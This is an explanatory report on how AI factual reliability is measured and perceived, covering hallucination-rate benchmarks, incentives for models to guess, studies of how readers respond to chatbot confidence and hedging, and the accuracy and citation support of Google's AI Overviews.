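The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. The rate is therefore not the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, which is

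i / N = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Neither figure estimates how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use, because the questions are hard by design and most products can search the web. Jackson and colleagues also note that all the questions are in English, and that GPT-5's phrasing may favour models from the same family.

### How a better model can have a higher rate

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. The company later cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

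The difference between those two numbers, 12%, is the share of questions that Fable answers wrongly. It gives no correct answer to 21% of questions, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Claude 4.1 Opus answers 31% of questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is about 49%. The newer model gives far fewer wrong answers but has the higher hallucination rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of all questions answered wrongly | Net score |
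|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer question set) | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |

A model's rate can rise because it learns more. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40, for a rate of 20/60, or 33%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 20/40, or 50%.

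In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. It reported 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The leaderboard also shows a rate of 4% for Carbon at medium effort. How long a model reasons before answering can evidently change how readily it guesses, so a rate is hard to interpret without the effort setting.

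The choice between a model that knows more but guesses and a more cautious one depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −k, the average value per question is accuracy minus k times the share answered wrongly. GPT-5 gets 23 more questions right per 100 than Claude 4.5 Haiku and about 28 more wrong, so Haiku is the better choice once k exceeds 0.83. Compared with Grok 4, which guesses less than GPT-5, Haiku is better only when k is above about 1.3.

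The same calculation gives a rough comparison between Fable, the current leader, and Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is outside the top three by net score, and the third-placed entry has 64, so with a rate of 4%, Argon's accuracy can be no higher than about 66%. If it is that high, Fable gets 13 more questions right per 100 and about 11 more wrong, and Argon becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does about 1.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. If Argon's accuracy were only 50%, that threshold would be about 2.9 times. These calculations assume that declining to answer does no harm, which isn't true when a product has to pass the question to a person.

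Jackson and colleagues place Haiku among the models with "lower knowledge and higher reliability". That is fair if reliability means avoiding wrong answers, which Haiku did by answering less often. But a user might take it to mean that Haiku's answers are usually right. Leaving out partial answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong (about 22 wrong for every 16 right), compared with 56% of GPT-5's.

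A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so very small models can also get low rates by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis found that the lowest rate on the leaderboard in June 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to be a good source of knowledge.

### Adding knowledge and caution back together

Many buyers will see neither figure, only a model's place in the company's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page explains how nine tests combine into one Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience has a weight of 15%, of which accuracy gets 10% and one minus the hallucination rate gets 5%. Out of a possible 15 points, a model therefore earns

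10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

Fable earns about 10.04 points. A model that declined everything would earn 5, slightly more than the 4.85 that GPT-5's launch figures would bring.

The formula can also lower the points of a model that already knows a lot when it learns more answers. If Fable learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all from those it now declines, its accuracy would rise to 80%. But its rate would also rise, from 12/21 to 12/20, and its points would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00. If it instead corrected the same number of wrong answers, its points would rise to 10.25. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because it divides wrong answers by all the questions.

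### Why most tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because the tests developers care about reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, while declining to answer scores 0. Guessing is better however small p is, even when guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

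They tried such a question on DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, asking for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets k = t / (1 − t), since k / (1 + k) then equals t. For a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point, and for 90% it is 9. For 75% it is 3, although the paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

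Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the threshold, in well-known tests as well as specialised tests of hallucination. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They think a model trained to admit ignorance would fall in the rankings that matter most.

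AA-Omniscience follows half of this advice. A wrong answer subtracts 1 point from the net score, so answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%. But the prompt doesn't specify how much "better" it is to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows the instruction but misses points, because it declines many questions it would probably get right. Differences between models' scores therefore partly reflect how they interpret this vague instruction.

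It is hard to settle how large the penalty should be. At launch, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36, and Jackson and colleagues suggest cutting the penalty to half a point in a future version. By the rule above, that would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%, so models would gain by giving some answers that are more likely wrong than right. The leading models now have net scores in the sixties, so declining every question no longer looks like a good result, and there is less reason to make the change.

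### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues concede that any threshold in a general test is somewhat arbitrary, because the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, and that differs between users and applications. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and whether the model hedged, left out doubtful details or asked the user a question. A long biography may contain one false date or twenty, and their framework counts it as an error either way. They warn that giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still improves scores when the search finds nothing.

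Another objection concerns the paper's theory of where these errors begin. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will make some errors even if its training text contains none. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect the error rate to be at least about the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework behind this result, by Kalai and Vempala, defines truth only by the training documents. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. This criticism applies less to the 2025 paper because it lets the analyst decide which statements count as errors. The paper's argument about test scores doesn't depend on the framework.

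However, that argument proves only that guessing is the best strategy for getting a high score on such tests, not that the tests are the main reason current models guess. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are tested on much the same public benchmarks, yet their rates are 4% and 59%. Developers can evidently train a model to decline to answer without waiting for the benchmarks to change. The benchmarks do affect whether declining lowers a model's ranking, and Artificial Analysis has reduced that penalty by giving caution a weight of 5% in its overall index.

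### Why a low rate is not yet calibration

A model that rarely guesses declines most of the questions it would get wrong. It may be able to separate those from the questions it would get right, at least at one confidence threshold, or it may just decline a lot. Either way, this is little evidence that its confidence is accurate. Suppose models D and E both have a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 10% chance on each of another 50. D's confidence is 90% on the first group and 10% on the second, so D is perfectly calibrated. E's confidence is 55% on the first group and 45% on the second, so E is poorly calibrated, but if both models answer only when their confidence is above 50%, they decline the same questions.

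If a wrong answer loses 1 point, both models answer the first 50 questions and decline the rest. Each gets 45 right and 5 wrong, with a hallucination rate of 9% (5/55) and a net score of 40. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. D still answers 50 questions and scores 45 − 15 = 30, while E declines everything and scores zero, even though the two models scored the same on the original test.

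Kalai and colleagues propose checking for "behavioral calibration" by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at several stated thresholds. The model doesn't have to give a probability, but it must become more selective, by the right amount, as the penalty for wrong answers rises.

When a model does give probabilities, a single run can cover every threshold. Artificial Analysis does this in its Decision Index, a separate ranking for models that choose from fixed options and attach a probability to each. Suppose that at threshold t a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and declining earns zero. This is the penalty rule in different units, since the loss is still t / (1 − t) times the gain. A model with confidence p answers at every threshold below p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns p − p²/2 if it is right and loses p²/2 if it is wrong. Artificial Analysis multiplies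 the result by 100 and adds 50, which gives

score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the scale, this is the reward for correctness and calibration that Damani and colleagues used in training. A version of AA-Omniscience with fixed options is one of the six tests in the ranking. On that version, D would score higher than E.

### Whether the same question gets the same answer

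The published AA-Omniscience scores come from a single pass through the questions. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the net score barely changed. Individual answers can still change from run to run without affecting the score, as long as the gains and losses cancel out. For example, DeepSeek-V3's three different wrong birthdays would count as one wrong answer in each of three runs, so the score would stay the same.

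Google DeepMind released a test of this kind of stability in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. A lenient score credits a model if it succeeds at least once on a family, while a strict score requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related variants.

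The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and had perfect lenient scores, but their strict scores averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Repetition alone explains part of the gap, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict score is more useful for a program that repeats a task thousands of times without supervision.

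*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. The test doesn't support Rojas's conclusion that the best model still fails about one easy question in thirteen, which Rojas applies to people checking a tax calculation or summarising a contract clause. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images. Astra's results also show that a model can be consistent without being cautious, since it guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer correctly.

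Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, studied how consistent AI answers are from day to day rather than across repeated attempts. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. They then marked by hand the replies to 22 questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. They judged the replies on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

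The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive ones. In a handful of cases, however, models were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving its earlier, coherent answer altogether. Someone who asks only once can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Several models also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current.

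A model can be consistent and wrong, for example when it repeats last month's benefit rate after the government changes it. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after its fact checkers had written about them. Asking again is still an easy check. If the facts have not changed and two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but two matching answers may repeat the same mistake.

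## The UC Irvine experiments: what readers infer from wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Irvine, tested how well people can tell whether a chatbot's answer is right when they see only its text and not the model's internal confidence. They published the paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

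### How the experiments worked

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for trivia questions with answers of about two words. Newer models have superseded all three. For MMLU, the internal confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, scaled so that the four letters' probabilities added up to 1. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true".

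The researchers then picked 350 multiple-choice questions for each model and 336 trivia questions, spread across low, medium and high internal confidence. This made the trivia set much harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a 5,000-question sample right, but only 63% of the 336.

The 301 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. Each read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Those with multiple-choice questions then gave their own answers. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording and length.

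### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers and colleagues compare readers' estimates with the model's internal confidence in two ways. The "calibration gap" is the difference in how well calibrated they are, measured with expected calibration error (ECE). The "discrimination gap" is the difference in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, measured with AUROC.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
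|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The discrimination gaps were 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model's internal confidence would be higher for the right one about three times in four, while readers' confidence would be higher for it only about three times in five. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

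The tiny calibration gap for GPT-4o mini is misleading, because the model's internal confidence tended to be too low and readers' estimates were often too high, by similar amounts.

The choice of questions also affects the calibration gap. Suppose a reader correctly believed that GPT-4o mini gets 85% of trivia questions right, and gave 85% as her estimate every time. On the 336 selected questions, she would have been overconfident by 22 points even if she hadn't misread the text. The discrimination gap is better evidence that the text misleads readers, because AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of their estimates.

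### What wording and length did

In the second experiment, each explanation began with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third and shortest type, at about nine words, gave the answer and the degree of certainty but no reasons.

Readers' estimates rose with each step up in stated certainty, for all three models. They also rose with length. The Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't, was 25 for long explanations against short ones and over 100 for short ones against the nine-word version. Yet readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word ones. The extra text made people surer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. (Both figures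 are close to chance partly because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of the model's internal confidence.)

The prompts changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When prompted to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which makes no sense for carts that are stuck together. A shorter version ended by naming a different option as correct. Some of the fall in readers' confidence may therefore be a reaction to bad arguments rather than to hedging.

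To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher. In these cases, the discrimination gap shrank by about a third for PaLM 2, half for GPT-4o mini and two thirds for GPT-3.5.

These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUROC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, a little over half the best-case improvement. No participant used a chatbot whose wording followed its confidence from one question to the next, so none had the chance to learn that its hedges reflected its confidence.

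Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time. They were better at telling when to doubt the model, but they had no better answer to give.

### Why assured answers persuade

Steyvers and colleagues think readers processed the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue to accuracy. They cite similar findings about people, including that readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive even though the content was the same.

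People make a similar inference from tone, taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Psychologists call this the "confidence heuristic". In a 2004 study by Price and Stone, participants compared two financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. They tended to assume that the adviser with the more extreme, overconfident forecasts knew more, and to prefer him to the moderate, better calibrated one.

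The heuristic is reasonable among people who know each other, because those who know a subject usually sound surer and a colleague who bluffs gets a reputation for it. A chatbot's assured tone has other causes. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training produces more long, detailed answers because the people who rate answers prefer them. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, it continues with whatever text makes that answer look likely. Their own procedure encouraged this, since they fixed the answer first and then asked the model to explain it.

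In 2007, Tenney and colleagues reported two experiments on the credibility of witnesses. An error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail than if they had expressed doubt about it. After an error, the less confident witness could seem more credible. The researchers interpreted this to mean that people infer how well calibrated a speaker is.

Systems B and C from the first section show why this is good reasoning. When they state 95% confidence, B is right 80% of the time and C is right 95% of the time. A correct answer is only about 1.2 times as likely from C as from B, so it is weak evidence that the system is C. A wrong answer is four times as likely from B (20% against 5%), so it takes about eight correct answers to offset one wrong answer.

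A reader may get one answer from a chatbot and never learn whether it was right. Even a regular user can judge the model only by the answers she checks, and the developer may replace it before she has checked enough of them. Other people's bad experiences are mostly in conversations she can't see. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews how we decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

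### Fluency and persuasion in newer experiments

Seeing an AI's errors may not cancel the effect of a good explanation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of the 20 test questions, participants found out whether they had been right.

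The explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. They did not significantly change how often people decided correctly (p = 0.44). Marusich and colleagues had expected the persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but this did not happen. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length, so this is evidence about the presence and style of an explanation rather than its length.

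A conversational manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar attributes this to replies seeming tailored to the person asking. *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment, and reports that it involved 477 adults and false health advice. It adds that checking the facts protected people, but only about half of them did so.

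Wrong advice can also make people surer of themselves. In July 2026, PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reported on five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who received wrong AI advice gave correct answers a third as often and were more than twice as confident that they were right. Few people remember such details, so the effects may be smaller on subjects people know something about.

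### What happens when a chatbot hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, warned that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, so people may rely too much on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, having the model say when it is unsure, in a 2024 paper whose title begins "I'm Not Sure, But...". They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies included first-person doubt, as in the title, people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the gain in accuracy to less reliance on wrong answers, though some of this reliance remained. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

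In a study at Aalborg University, 24 participants generally rated a chatbot's confident answers as more credible, but some became sceptical when it sounded overconfident and couldn't support its claims. Some found the uncertain answers more honest.

The effect of a warning also depends on its form. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Marking individual uncertain words made people more likely to agree with the AI but no better at finding its errors. A single indication for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertain relations between parts of the answer did the same, and people also clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can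 also raise trust even when they give weak support.

### Whether hedges follow internal confidence

These experiments ask how people respond to a hedge. For the response to be useful, the model has to hedge on the right answers. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure of "faithfulness" for this. For each claim in a reply, it compares how decisive the wording is with the model's internal confidence:

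faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would infer from the words. Internal confidence comes from asking the model again and seeing how far the new answers agree with the original one.

Faithfulness does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model replies that the capital of Australia is "probably Sydney". If readers take "probably" to mean 70%, and 14 of 20 repeated answers match it, the reply's faithfulness is 1, even though the capital is Canberra. Faithful wording gives readers calibrated information only if the model's internal confidence is calibrated, which post-training often prevents.

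Yona and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested answered decisively even when their internal uncertainty was substantial. Prompting the models to express doubt sometimes produced hedges, but the hedges did not match the models' internal confidence well.

That comparison relies on how people interpret the words. A model might use "perhaps" in an odd but consistent way, and a developer could then translate it into a level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it used that phrase, then checked whether the average held for new sentences.

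Within one set of questions, it held fairly well, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. Applying the averages to a different set raised the errors to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 from 0.11 to 0.26. This is partly because the same phrase tended to go with higher internal confidence on easier questions, so "probably" can indicate a different level of confidence in an answer about geography than in one about medicine.

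The phrases were also hard to tell apart. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the phrases' averages was only 8% of their mean. Larger models used their phrases more consistently, but with less difference between the phrases.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the largest Qwen model kept hedging phrases in only a weakly stable order from one set of questions to the next, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.27. The correlations were 0.86 and 0.88 when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as one of the phrases. For these models, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedges, but not much from which hedge it chooses.

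### Correcting the words

A developer can try to fix this in the prompt. *MetaFaith* (2025) studied how different prompts affect faithfulness, and Liu and Cohan later tested one that tells the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. They report that such prompts bring the wording closer to what human readers would expect, but in their tests the phrases became even less distinct from one another.

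Another option is further training. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added hedges to a model's own answers to reflect how much its answers to the same question varied, then fine-tuned the model on these hedged answers. They aimed to change the wording of its answers but not their content.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model alone and rewrite its replies. In the version that worked best, the raw confidence μ is the share of 20 sampled answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning. They correct it with a formula fitted to questions whose answers they have already marked:

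μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b)

Here logit(μ) is ln(μ / (1 − μ)), σ converts the result back into a probability, and w and b are the two fitted numbers. The system then looks up phrases that convey about that much confidence and has a language model rewrite the reply using them.

This version cut a form of ECE, calculated from the confidence the wording conveyed, by 50% on MMLU, 59% on a reading test and 45% on TruthfulQA. When the researchers fitted the correction on one test and used it on another, the reductions ranged from 30% to 62%. However, three small language models stood in for human readers. The researchers checked these models against a set of human ratings, but they have not yet shown that people rely on the rewritten answers more sensibly.

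Yeh and colleagues also use the word "faithfulness", but with a different meaning. They compare the wording with whether the answer was right, and penalize wrong answers most when readers would agree that they sound confident. The penalty was 2.93 for one group of wrong answers, where the readings averaged 81% and agreed closely, and 0.49 for another, where they averaged 66% and varied widely. The false "probably Sydney" would therefore get full marks for faithfulness in Yona's sense but not in Yeh's.

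Like other forms of recalibration, the correction doesn't improve discrimination. System B would end up with the same "probably" on every answer.

### The objection that hedging is useless

Many people find a chatbot that hedges on everything worse than one that never hedges. Constant hedging cannot show readers which answers to check, and it may make them distrust correct answers. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a user's own guesses are right half the time. If constant hedging leads her to ignore a quarter of the system's answers at random and guess instead, her accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5%.

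The objection is weaker when the reader can check the answers. In the first section, the reader with the library got more answers right by looking everything up than by accepting every confident answer. But if every answer were hedged, she would have to do 100 searches, and she got a better result with 40 when C expressed doubt about only some answers.

General warnings do not always make people distrust correct answers. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people true answers and answers with minor or major fabrications, with or without a warning that the content might be inaccurate. The warning helped people detect the fabrications and had no significant effect on how true the correct answers seemed. A warning may lose its effect if people see it every day.

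Models can hedge selectively only as well as they can recognise their own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that withholds doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% also has to withhold more than half of its correct ones. If the model hedges instead, the reader still gets those answers, but many of the answers it hedges will be right.

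As a rough calculation, suppose a model's internal confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75. To hedge 80% of its wrong answers, the model must also hedge about 46% of its right ones, or about 27% if the AUROC is 0.85. If the model with the 0.75 AUROC is right 80% of the time, its hedged answers are still right about 70% of the time and its unhedged ones about 92%. If readers would take "I'm not sure" as a reason to ignore these hedged answers, "Probably, but check this if it matters" would describe them better.

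## Google's AI Overviews: correct answers, weak citations and the top of the page

People often get an AI answer on Google without asking for one. Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024. These are summaries that its Gemini model writes, and they usually appear above the ordinary search results. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that they had over 2.5 billion monthly users. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read such summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

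Google's system finds web pages relevant to the search, Gemini composes an answer, and the overview normally links to some of the pages. In principle, a reader can check each statement by opening a link. The fine print underneath reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." A help page, Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, is blunter: overviews "can and will make mistakes". (The next section covers a Munich judgment against Google and the question of who pays for wrong answers.)

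### What gives an overview its authority

An overview gets its authority from its place at the top of the page, Google's name, its direct wording and its links. The name matters because people already relied on the search engine. "People trust Google Search to provide accurate information," the company wrote in *AI Overviews*, a 2024 post about a run of odd and mistaken overviews.

None of these features depends on how sure the system is of a particular answer. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, overviews are meant to appear where they add something to the ordinary results and where the company has "high confidence" in their quality. Confidence therefore affects whether an overview appears, but an answer that barely passes the threshold looks the same as one that passes easily. In *Google Search* (2026), Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews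 technology for families, describes the visual formatting as consistent and notes that users can't turn the feature off. In its tests, right and wrong answers came with the same confidence.

Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read in the overview that there were "no credible reports" of his death, then noticed a Daily Mail article about the death directly below it.

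### How often people open the links

Many people do not read past the overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (July 2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. They clicked a link inside an overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

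Google called Pew's methodology flawed and its searches unrepresentative, as PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reported. The study does have weaknesses. Pew reran the March searches in April to see which ones produced overviews, and the overviews may have changed by then. It also counted only the first three links in each overview. Overviews may also appear on the kinds of search where people click less anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the differences in clicking remained after they allowed for each person's habits and the length and form of the search. They also note that a phone may not show any sources until the reader taps "Show more".

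An experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 times for those who could not. Even with the overview hidden, 54% of these searches ended without a click to an outside site, and showing it raised that share to 72%. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches.

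In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that means all clicks from pages with an overview, the rate is roughly three clicks per 100 overviews, which is still very low but higher than Pew found.

The drop in clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where people clicked 0.32 times per search with the overview and 0.60 times without it. When the overview was lower down, they clicked 0.68 times with it and 0.69 times without it. Google chose the positions, so the lower overviews may have appeared for different kinds of question. Even so, the contrast suggests that much of an overview's authority comes from its position.

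People who don't click the links in an AI Overview don't necessarily believe what it says. Someone checking the spelling of a name, for example, may have no reason to look further. In a Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Many people apparently stop at an overview without trusting it much. Because so few people open the links, any effect the links have on trust comes mostly from their presence.

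### Oumi's analysis: more right answers, less support

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how accurate Google's AI Overviews are, and published the results in April 2026. The Star reprinted the Times article as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of factual questions with short, known answers. It put them to Google in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

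OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly. Oumi's model, HallOumi++, then compared every claim in the overview with the linked passages.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews that the links did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

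The 54% comes from multiplying 85% by the 63% of correct overviews that had full support. The 39% is Oumi's own figure.

"Correct" and "supported" apply to different parts of the text. An overview is correct if it answers the question, even if other details are wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that gave the right age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date. If the question was about his age, that overview would count as correct. Full support requires a source for every claim, so longer overviews have more chances to fail. In February, the linked passages supported 67% of individual claims. If each claim had a 67% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an overview with two claims would have full support 45% of the time, and one with four claims only 20%. Some of the 56% may therefore be overviews with a well-sourced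 answer and one unsupported detail.

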